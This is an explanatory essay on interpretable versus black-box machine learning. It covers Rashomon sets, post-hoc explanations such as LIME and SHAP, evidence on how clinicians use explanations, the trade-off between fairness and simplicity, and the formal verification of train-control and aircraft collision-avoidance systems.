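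The theorem does not guarantee that a readable model will match the best complex one on a particular hospital's data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr write that most of its conditions are hard to check. A model is "simple" in the mathematical sense if it belongs to a smaller class, and doctors may still find it unreadable. The best model in F may also perform poorly compared with a model outside F. Models in the Rashomon set can, by definition, be somewhat less accurate than the best model in F. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1% to 3% as a typical margin, which is as large as many of the accuracy gaps the theory is supposed to explain away.

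### Why noise makes the set larger

The noise formula implies that noise enlarges the set of models that count as near the best. Noise multiplies every gap by 1 − 2*e*, so a margin of θ on noisy labels includes every model within θ/(1 − 2*e*) of the best on clean labels. If θ is two points and *e* is 0.4, the margin on clean labels is ten points, so the model that was right 95% of the time now counts as equal to the perfect one.

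Semenova and colleagues describe a longer route that includes the behaviour of the person building the model:

1. Noise makes the loss more variable from case to case. For the 95% model, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 on clean labels and 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.18 at *e* = 0.2.
2. With more variance, training accuracy becomes a worse guide to accuracy on new cases.
3. The builder notices this on held-out data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
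4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is good.

Semenova and colleagues prove that variance increases, and they prove step 4 for decision trees under assumptions about the leaves and about uninformative inputs. They support the rest with experiments. On four datasets, adding noise lowered the tree depth that cross-validation selected, and on 19 datasets the Rashomon ratio fell as the class became more complex. When they added up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets and kept the class fixed, the number of good trees grew on average. They say that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments. Part of the increase in step 4 comes from a smaller denominator, because the simpler class has fewer bad models.

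In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues prove that random label noise favours simpler models. For any method that minimises error rate plus λ times complexity, noise at rate e has on average the same effect as raising the penalty from λ to λ/(1 − 2e). For example, with λ = 0.01 and 40% noise, the rule-list algorithm CORELS behaves as if the penalty were 0.05 on clean data, so a new rule has to correct errors on 5% of the clean cases instead of 1%. A summary of the same work by Boner and colleagues lists eight datasets on rearrest and credit for which trees with four to ten leaves matched the accuracy of black boxes.

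### Two older arguments

Long before these theorems, Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that "improper" linear models, which weight variables equally instead of fitting the weights, still predicted numerical outcomes better than experts' intuition did.

*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells the example of a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In the data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse.

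Equal weights have no estimation error because they are fixed in advance. They often have little approximation error too. Suppose the ideal score gives one standardised input twice the weight of another. The equal-weight score then has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal score if the inputs are uncorrelated, and 0.98 if the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's stronger conclusion that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as regression.

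Later results support Dawes's claim about intuition better than Kahneman's claim about regression. In Ustun and Rudin's comparison, a table that used only +1 and −1 points matched an optimised one at ranking released prisoners but not at ranking incomes, and it was badly calibrated on both tasks. Someone also has to choose the inputs and know whether each one should add or subtract a point.

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, turned to the comparisons themselves. Simple methods typically come close to sophisticated ones, he argued, and other uncertainties can swamp the remaining difference. The population may change after training, for example, or the available records may come from an unrepresentative group. Several statisticians replied:

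- Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers overhype new methods, but said that this doesn't rule out important progress. Early gains are simply easier to make.
- Stine (2006), in his own *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing in practice.
- Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence for simple rules. He also described a way to compare classifiers when the costs of mistakes are unknown, so that a small gain isn't always irrelevant.

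In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and accepted Friedman's example of software that reads zip codes, where the data probably change little over time. Models that courts use fit Hand's argument better, because moving a model to another state reduced accuracy far more than choosing an interpretable one did. But interpretable models lost about as much accuracy in the move as other models. Changing populations are therefore a reason to care less about small differences in accuracy, though not by themselves a reason to prefer the simple model.

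### Where the explanation should fail

If noise and good approximation explain the near-ties, complex models should do better where labels are clean and the pattern is complicated, as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge. Images and language are the obvious cases, but this also applies to some tabular data. On the forestry dataset that Elhadri and colleagues used, logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942. On another of their datasets, logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost, scoring 0.701 to XGBoost's 0.716.

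Clean labels alone don't guarantee that a complex model will beat a simple one. The labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contain little noise, but the classes are so distinct that almost any method does well. Noisy outcomes don't guarantee a tie either. Whether a particular Dane develops pancreatic cancer is largely chance, yet the network that used the order of past diagnoses still beat the simpler model. The simpler model couldn't represent the information in that order, so step 2 of the theorem failed.

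Tabular foundation models now lead on most benchmarks for noisy problems, though often by only 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC. Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks had made no noticeable progress on many such problems because they can't was therefore too strong.

Other recent work also finds that interpretability reduces performance. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that decides 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules. The average cost of its decisions was 9.1% higher than XGBoost's. Most of the increase came from one group of kidneys on which XGBoost also performed poorly, while for another group the rules added essentially no cost. A complex model can help with difficult cases only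 if the difficulty comes from complicated patterns rather than randomness.

It would be useful to know how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose before building it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, a dataset's characteristics indicated which methods would do best, usually explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. There was no such pattern when the task was to predict a category, as it is in most high-stakes decisions. The methods that search for the smallest models also took significantly longer to train.

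### Equal accuracy, different decisions

When many models are equally accurate, the choice among them can determine what happens to a person. When Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, a 24-year-old man with two prior offences would have fallen under an extra rule in only three of the runs.

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) defines two measures of disagreement among good models. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other good model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if a single other good model replaced the current one. On one set of rearrest data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% among linear models within one percentage point of the best. On data about violent rearrest, good models gave conflicting predictions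 for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

The noise that helps simple models compete also makes room for these conflicts. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often two good models disagree, averaged over all the distinct sets of predictions that good models make:

average disagreement ≤ 2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ,

where L is the best model's error rate. With a margin of one point, the limit is about 13% if the best model is wrong 5% of the time, and about 46% if it is wrong 32% of the time, as in Broward.

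When several models are equally accurate, a court could also choose the one that treats groups most evenly or the one whose predicted risk never falls as prior offences rise. Rudin and colleagues describe software that lists every good small tree for a dataset, and include a display of the 1,365 best for the COMPAS data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient way to compute such sets. With the full list, a court could check whether all the good trees make the same prediction for a defendant, and treat the case as undecided if they don't.

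Good neural networks also make different predictions from one another, though nobody can list them all in this way. Rudin and colleagues cite work on medical images and health records in which changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training, could greatly change how the trained model behaved.

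## Is an interpretable model safer than a black box with explanations?

A hospital that wants the more accurate model can keep the black box and add a second program that explains each prediction. These explanations are called post hoc because the program produces them after the prediction, without changing the model. Rudin argues that they are not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. If they were, doctors could have both the black box's accuracy and the reasons for its predictions. How far Rudin's argument holds depends on what the explanation programs compute.

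### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME fits a small model around a single case. To explain one patient's predicted risk, it goes through four steps:

1. It makes perhaps 1,000 altered copies of the patient's record, each with a somewhat different pulse, age and so on.
2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the real patient.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the black box's outputs.

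The weights are the explanation. A weight of 0.5 on pulse means that each extra beat per minute raises the predicted risk by about half a percentage point for patients like this one.

LIME works well if the black box's predictions are nearly linear for patients similar to this one. Suppose instead that the black box predicts a 10% risk for any pulse below 110 and 30% for any pulse above, and the patient's pulse is 108. LIME's altered copies of the patient's data fall on both sides of the jump, so it fits a sloped line across it, and the doctor concludes that each extra beat raises the risk. But the black box predicts the same risk at 90 beats as at 100.

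SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. It starts from the model's average prediction, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. The size of each change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. In an invented example, a model's average predicted risk is 10%. For one patient, the prediction becomes 20% with only pulse, 15% with only age, and 40% with both.

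| Order | Pulse adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse first | 10 points | 20 points |
| Age first | 25 points | 5 points |
| **Average (SHAP)** | **17.5 points** | **12.5 points** |

The two contributions add up to exactly 30 points, the difference between this patient's risk and the average. A doctor might conclude that without the effect of age the risk would be 40 − 12.5 = 27.5%, but the model's figure is 20%. The figures differ because half of the 30 points comes from the combination of a fast pulse and old age, and SHAP splits that half between the two inputs.

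Ten inputs can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the average from a sample of orders, which adds some error. Even so, SHAP ranked the inputs more accurately than LIME in the cardiovascular survey.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin reasons roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the black box.
2. If it matched the black box for every possible patient, the hospital could use the explanation by itself and would not need the black box.
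3. An explanation that is simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong somewhere.
4. The user can't tell where. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor who can't tell which one has reason to distrust both the explanation and the black box.

Step 4 is a little too strong. When an explanation makes its own predictions, a program can compare them with the black box's and flag every patient for whom they differ. The harder problem is that two models can make the same prediction but reach it differently.

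Rudin's example is COMPAS, a model that predicts rearrest. Most such models use age and criminal record but not race. Because both inputs are correlated with race in American data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule such as "predict an arrest if the person is black". The news organisation ProPublica fitted a weighted sum that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be a weighted sum, so the race term may only reflect a poor fit. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. LIME and SHAP usually avoid this particular mistake because they vary only the inputs that the black box uses.

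SHAP also fits step 1 poorly, since its contributions add up to the exact prediction. Its weakness is that it is incomplete, which Rudin objects to separately. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output, but doesn't show what the network did with them. Rudin shows a photograph for which the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map explaining "transverse flute".

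Another objection concerns facts that are not in the data. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to account for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already reflects the brutality of an assault will give it too little weight. Publishing the list of inputs would correct that assumption, even for a neural network, but it would not help the judge decide how much to raise the risk. That decision is easier with a table that shows how many points a comparable fact earns.

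### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) turns Rudin's complaint into a measurement. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation.

They trained four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets and explained many of the training cases with SHAP. For each input, they plotted SHAP's contributions against the input's value and averaged them in 20 bins to get a curve. Adding up the curves predicts a new case, much as in an EBM, but only the overall level is fitted further. They did the same with LIME. The AUROCs below measure how well each method predicted the real outcome on the datasets with a yes-no answer. The last column gives the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that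 the rebuilt model reproduced on all 13 datasets.

| Predictor | AUROC | Black box's variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's position. A hospital that chose the black box would gain 0.017 in AUROC, and its doctors would learn almost as much about the outcome from the SHAP curves as from the additive model. They add that the figures don't settle questions such as whether a patient or defendant can contest a decision.

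On the opposite reading of the same figures, the black box is more accurate than the additive model because it uses combinations of inputs, which a sum of one-input curves can't represent. The SHAP curves would therefore describe the part of the black box that an additive model could have matched, but miss the part that makes it more accurate.

Average fidelity is also a poor guide to single cases. Suppose the black box's predicted risks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A rebuilt model that is exactly right for 91% of patients and off by 30 points for the other 9% would reproduce about 80% of the variation, and so would one that is off by 9 points for everybody. Rudin worries about the first kind of model, but both have the same average fidelity. Nor does average fidelity directly measure SHAP's errors for individual patients, because some of the loss comes from averaging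 the contributions into curves.

Selbæk and Hammer report that they excluded one dataset because a single model's reconstruction, made with another explanation method, was so bad that it dominated every average. Excluding it makes sense when comparing typical performance, but a safety engineer would want to study that dataset first.

Standard quality scores for explanations may not catch such failures. Selbæk and Hammer scrambled the curves so that the effects were matched to the wrong input values. The intact explanation scored better than the scrambled one on infidelity, a common measure, in only 35% of comparisons. Two other measures, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, did even worse.

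### What people do with a transparent model

If people can follow a model's calculation, they should be better at noticing when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a regression. The regression used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same for all but one, so almost the only difference was how the model was displayed.

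People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied their model's predictions.

The last apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

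Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it corrected the model more than the others did, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

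These participants were not property experts, and the black box was the same regression with its weights hidden. The experiments are good evidence that showing a calculation doesn't by itself help people catch errors, but weaker evidence about a doctor who uses the same scoring table every day.

Studies with clinicians have mostly tested explanations added to a neural network, and the results are mixed. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants looked at photographs of faces and chose between five genetic conditions and "unaffected". They then saw the AI's prediction and chose again. One group also saw saliency maps and a relevance score for each region of the face. Participants found the help useful, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed.

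*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports more worrying results. Physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. Across all the types, 50% of the physicians trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best type, a box around the suspicious area and a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false.

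Other studies found that explanations helped. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which researchers deliberately made some of the software's recommendations wrong. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. The review also found that people sometimes relied too much on the software, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, members of the public answered questions about radiology reports with an AI's help, and their pooled answers were more often correct when the AI's answers came with explanations.

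Users' approval of an explanation is weak evidence that it is faithful to the model. The heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts, often because the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One clinician approved of a chart because its top input was the one they would have guessed. The clinician would have been just as satisfied with a chart that showed the same top input but hid an error elsewhere in the model.

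None of these studies ran the experiment most needed to resolve the dispute, which is to give one group of doctors an interpretable model and another a black box with explanations, then compare their decisions.

### Medicine already uses treatments it cannot explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine should judge a model by whether it has passed good tests, not by whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, he noted, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. He wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is firm evidence that a less accurate model brings some other benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard set out this argument and reply to it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022).

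A convincing explanation can also do harm. For decades surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

Doctors' own decisions aren't very transparent or consistent either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), five experts rated every possible treatment choice in a set of complex cases. Physicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of 225 decisions, and they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case. So a hospital can't assume that physicians like these will spot a model's mistakes, with or without an explanation.

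Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine shouldn't ban every opaque model. Their main reply is that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with a prediction as well as on its accuracy. They cite research in which people rejected algorithms that outperformed them, especially algorithms they found opaque. A model that doctors understand and use could therefore save more lives than a slightly more accurate one they ignore.

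This could happen, but the apartment experiments found no sign that people followed a transparent model more closely. The comparison with drugs supports Hatherley and colleagues in a different way. Regulators approve a drug after trials that measure what happens to patients, while most comparisons of clinical models measure AUROC on old records. By London's own standard, a lead of 0.02 on such records justifies running a trial but doesn't yet justify preferring the black box.

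### Can simplicity create inequity?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can harm a disadvantaged group, although people often expect interpretable models to be fairer because anyone can inspect them for bias. Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. To illustrate with invented numbers, the college has 200 applicants with equally good grades. A student with a strong essay is worth 10 to the college and a student with a weak essay is worth 4, whichever group the student comes from.

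| Group | Strong essays | Weak essays | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 60 | 40 | 7.6 |
| Disadvantaged | 20 | 80 | 5.2 |
| Everyone | 80 | 120 | 6.4 |

Suppose the college admits 50 of them, and draws lots among applicants it scores equally. The result depends on what it takes into account:

| Rule | Average value of those admitted | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
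| Ignore essays | 6.4 | 50% |
| Ignore essays but favour the group with the higher average | 7.6 | 0% |
| Read only the disadvantaged group's essays and admit the strong ones first | 7.6 | 67% |
| Read all the essays | 10 | 25% |

When the college considers all the essays, it gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it ignores the essays, group membership helps predict their quality, and using it to select applicants excludes the disadvantaged group completely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simplification of this kind that ignores group membership creates an incentive to use it. They link this result to a field experiment in which racial gaps in callbacks widened after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

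Their other theorem corresponds to the third row. For every simple rule, there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both average value and the disadvantaged group's share, no matter how many people the college admits. For at least one number of admitted students, the more complex rule does strictly better on both.

The theorem does not imply that an accurate black box will be fairer. In the example, reading all the essays gives the most accurate rule but halves the disadvantaged group's share. The rule that improves both figures treats the two groups differently, which may be illegal when the group is defined by race or sex. The theorems also assume that each applicant's true value is known, while real models learn from records that may be biased.

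Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results cover decision trees, rule lists and models that drop inputs, because these group different people together and give them all the same score. The results do not directly apply to most scoring tables or to explainable boosting machines (EBMs), because the paper leaves weighted sums as an open question.

There is some evidence that short scoring tables have a similar problem. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examined all the good scoring tables for the COMPAS data and found that a tighter limit on the number of inputs left less room to choose a fair one. With five inputs, even the most equal table within 20% of the best had an 18.7-point gap between racial groups in predicted rearrest. *SoK* (2023), a review of wider research, concludes that the trade-off between fairness and interpretability varies with the data. A court should therefore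 measure how a simple model treats each group, and allow a few more inputs if they reduce the gap.

### The doctor and the auditor

The apartment experiments also show that transparency helps people examining a model more than people using it to price one apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading test case by reading the regression's weights, which showed them at once that it overvalued extra bathrooms. They write that the same analysis would have been harder with a black box. Those weights distracted the people pricing a single apartment.

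An auditor has days to study a model and can change it before anyone uses it, as the doctors did with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Rudin describes a similar benefit from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Predictions improved far more when the team read the models, found errors in the data and started again.

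Auditors can also test a black box by querying it. They would have found the same pattern in the pneumonia network by switching asthma on and off in invented patients, but only if they had thought to test asthma. Software can widen the search. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model uses only queries to audit clinical models with planted flaws. It must report each problem in a form that a program can check, such as an input whose effect contradicts medical knowledge. But faults found this way are harder to repair than faults in an EBM, which an auditor can correct by redrawing a curve. A neural network usually needs retraining and then another audit.

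A doctor with a patient waiting instead needs to notice when that patient is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's workings until they ask to see them. A hospital could do all of this with an EBM that its auditors have read curve by curve. It could also use a black box, but a doctor who asked to see the workings would get an approximation of them.

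## What can be proved about a simple system, and what about a neural network?

Auditing a model by querying it, like testing it, covers only the cases that someone thought to try. This limit matters little for a hospital ward score that misjudges several patients a week, because a few thousand records are enough to measure its error rate. It matters much more for a train controller or a collision-avoidance system, which must fail so rarely that no practical test could measure its failure rate.

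### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−rt). Engineers who see no failures in *t* hours can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.05 gives

t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

The program must run for 3,000 hours, or about four months, to support a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours, and for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, to support a rate below one in a billion hours.

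*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives one in a billion as the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. The limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure another way. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will last another *t₀* hours, which means that even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

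Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Other shortcuts also fall short:

- Engineers can fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement, but the later bugs take ever longer to find. In one set of data from Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.
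- They can test faster than real time. This works for a program that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years would then be enough. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs per second.
- They can have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote, but different teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

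The last point can undo most of the benefit. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one input in a million. But if all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version independently fails 10% of the time, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs because they leave less room for mistakes. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem for which proofs already did so.

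### Proving that trains cannot collide

Formal verification starts from a requirement in precise language and a mathematical model of the system. The engineer then shows, by proof or exhaustive search, that everything the model can do meets the requirement.

Take an invented one-way railway line made up of blocks. The requirement is that two trains never occupy the same block. The model records each train's block and allows only one kind of event, in which a train moves to the next block if that block is empty. The proof has two steps:

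1. At the start, every train stands in a different block.
2. Suppose that at some moment no two trains share a block. The next event moves one train into an empty block, so afterwards there are still no two trains in the same block.

The requirement therefore holds after any number of events, for any number of trains. On a short line, a computer could instead check every arrangement of empty and occupied blocks. Twenty blocks have about a million arrangements, but 100 have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check, so a long line needs the two-step argument.

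This model treats a train as a point. A real train has length and sometimes occupies two blocks at once. If the software marks a block as empty when the front of the train leaves it, the next train can hit the rear carriages. The proof would still be valid, because it is about the model. Someone who knows railways has to notice that the model differs from a real train.

*25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) describes how the Paris transport operator RATP came to rely on proofs after its tests missed bugs. In the late 1980s, RATP adopted its first software-based train control system, SACEM, for line A. The software passed validation, but track trials revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then checked the program with hand-written proofs and fixed safety bugs that the tests had not found.

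For line 14, a driverless metro line that opened in 1998, RATP required its supplier to use the B method. Programmers start from an abstract description, much like the one above, and add detail in stages until they reach code. At each stage, they must prove that the more detailed version still satisfies the earlier one. The finished program had about 86,000 lines, according to a 1999 paper by Behm and colleagues. By 2016 RATP had never needed to modify it. CLEARSY, which sells the proof software, says in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the train-control software was still in service when the line was extended in June 2024.

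A good record cannot by itself establish a very low failure rate. SACEM ran for 26 years, or 228,000 hours, with no detected unsafe behaviour. By the 3/r formula, this supports a rate below one failure in 76,000 hours, or one in 7.6 million if 100 trains are counted separately. Littlewood and Strigini mention an urban train processor whose limit was one failure in a trillion hours. Almost all the confidence in such a figure has to come from proof and other engineering evidence.

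The proof for line 14 covered the software's logic but not the electronics, so the designers added a separate coding technique that detects hardware computation errors. RATP used other tools to check the data describing each line. It was harder to show that the requirements for trains, trackside equipment and staff would together prevent a collision. Bonvoisin wrote that RATP had almost mastered safety-critical software but was far from mastering whole systems. In April 2016, RATP began a project to prove the system-level safety of another of its control systems.

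RATP also applies proof to finished programs from suppliers who do not use the B method, and each time it has found unsafe bugs that the normal validation had missed. Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division concerned with safety, does not give the number of bugs, but the finding is strong evidence that proof catches faults that careful testing misses. Replacing validation tests with proof also cut the total validation work by about 25%.

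### One collision-avoidance system, two forms

Aircraft collision avoidance allows a more direct comparison because engineers have built the same kind of system both as a table and as a set of neural networks. ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises aircraft on how to avoid others nearby.

The designers describe an encounter by a few numbers, such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds. They estimate the probability of each next state after each piece of advice, and they assign a very high cost to a collision and a small cost to an alert. A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest:

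cost of advice *a* in state *s* = immediate cost + sum over next states *s′* of P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost in *s′*.

In an invented example, a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an instruction to turn has a penalty of 5. One step before the aircraft meet, the chance of a collision is 2% if the aircraft flies on and 0.1% if it turns. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for flying on and 5 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 6 for turning. The computer uses the lower number, 6, to evaluate the states one step earlier. Repeating this produces a table of the expected penalty for each piece of advice in every state.

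This is a classical method. Anyone can look up an entry in the table, but the table is far too large to read through. The optimisation also does not guarantee safety in every state, because it weighs unlikely collisions against unnecessary alerts.

In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues published a formal analysis of the airliner version of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Their equations of motion assume that the other aircraft flies straight and that the pilot follows the advice with a known minimum acceleration. From these equations they proved conditions under which the advice keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. The proof doesn't cover cases where the other aircraft swerves. The designers had already optimised and simulated the system, but when Jeannin and colleagues compared its table of advice with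 the proved conditions, they found states in which the advice was unsafe.

The version for drones, ACAS Xu, advises turns. Its table took up over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in under 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Ladner and colleagues report that each network has five inputs, 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

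Katz and colleagues verified these networks in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. One requirement was that the network must not choose "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A computer could check the table for this by going through its entries and also dealing with the points between them, but a network has no entries to go through.

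Reluplex uses the fact that each of the 300 units outputs either its weighted sum or zero. If the choice between the two is fixed for every unit, the network becomes a set of weighted sums, and standard linear programming can determine whether it breaks the requirement. But there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of these choices. Reluplex therefore starts with no choices fixed, solves the linear part of the problem, and adjusts the units whose outputs don't match their inputs. It splits a unit into its two cases only when the adjustments keep failing.

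It proved some of the ten requirements and found counterexamples to others. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The annual competition for such tools now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of requirement and network. The task is now routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents it as a worked example for users of the company's commercial software.

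Jeannin and colleagues proved facts about flight paths, while Katz and colleagues proved facts only about the network's scores at a single moment. A network could therefore satisfy all ten requirements and still bring two aircraft together through a series of turns. Some newer tools, such as CORA, can analyse a network together with the vehicle it steers, over a limited period.

### How verifiers bound a network's output

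The most successful tools now calculate limits on what each layer can produce. Take a toy network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. Unit A computes *x*, unit B computes 1 − x, and the output is A + B. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.6. There are several ways to try to prove this:

- **Intervals.** A lies between 0 and 1, and so does B, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the requirement, because it ignores the fact that A and B cannot both be 1.
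- **Splitting.** If *x* is at most 0.5, A is at most 0.5 and B is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit, which proves the requirement.
- **Linear bounds.** If the tool keeps each unit as a formula in *x*, the output is x + (1 − x) = 1, and the proof needs no splitting.

In a real network, many units have a sum that is negative for some inputs and positive for others, so no single linear formula describes their output. If the sum *z* lies between −1 and 1, the tool can use (z + 1)/2 as an upper limit on the unit's output. At z = 0 this limit is 0.5, although the true output is 0. Later layers can multiply such errors until the final limit is useless. The tool can remove the error by treating negative and positive sums as separate cases, but splitting 30 units this way can produce a billion cases.

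The difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes network verification as NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. One competition benchmark shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle with *v* yes-no variables and *c* conditions becomes a network with *v* inputs and one layer of *c* + 2*v* units, and the network can break its requirement only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly too.

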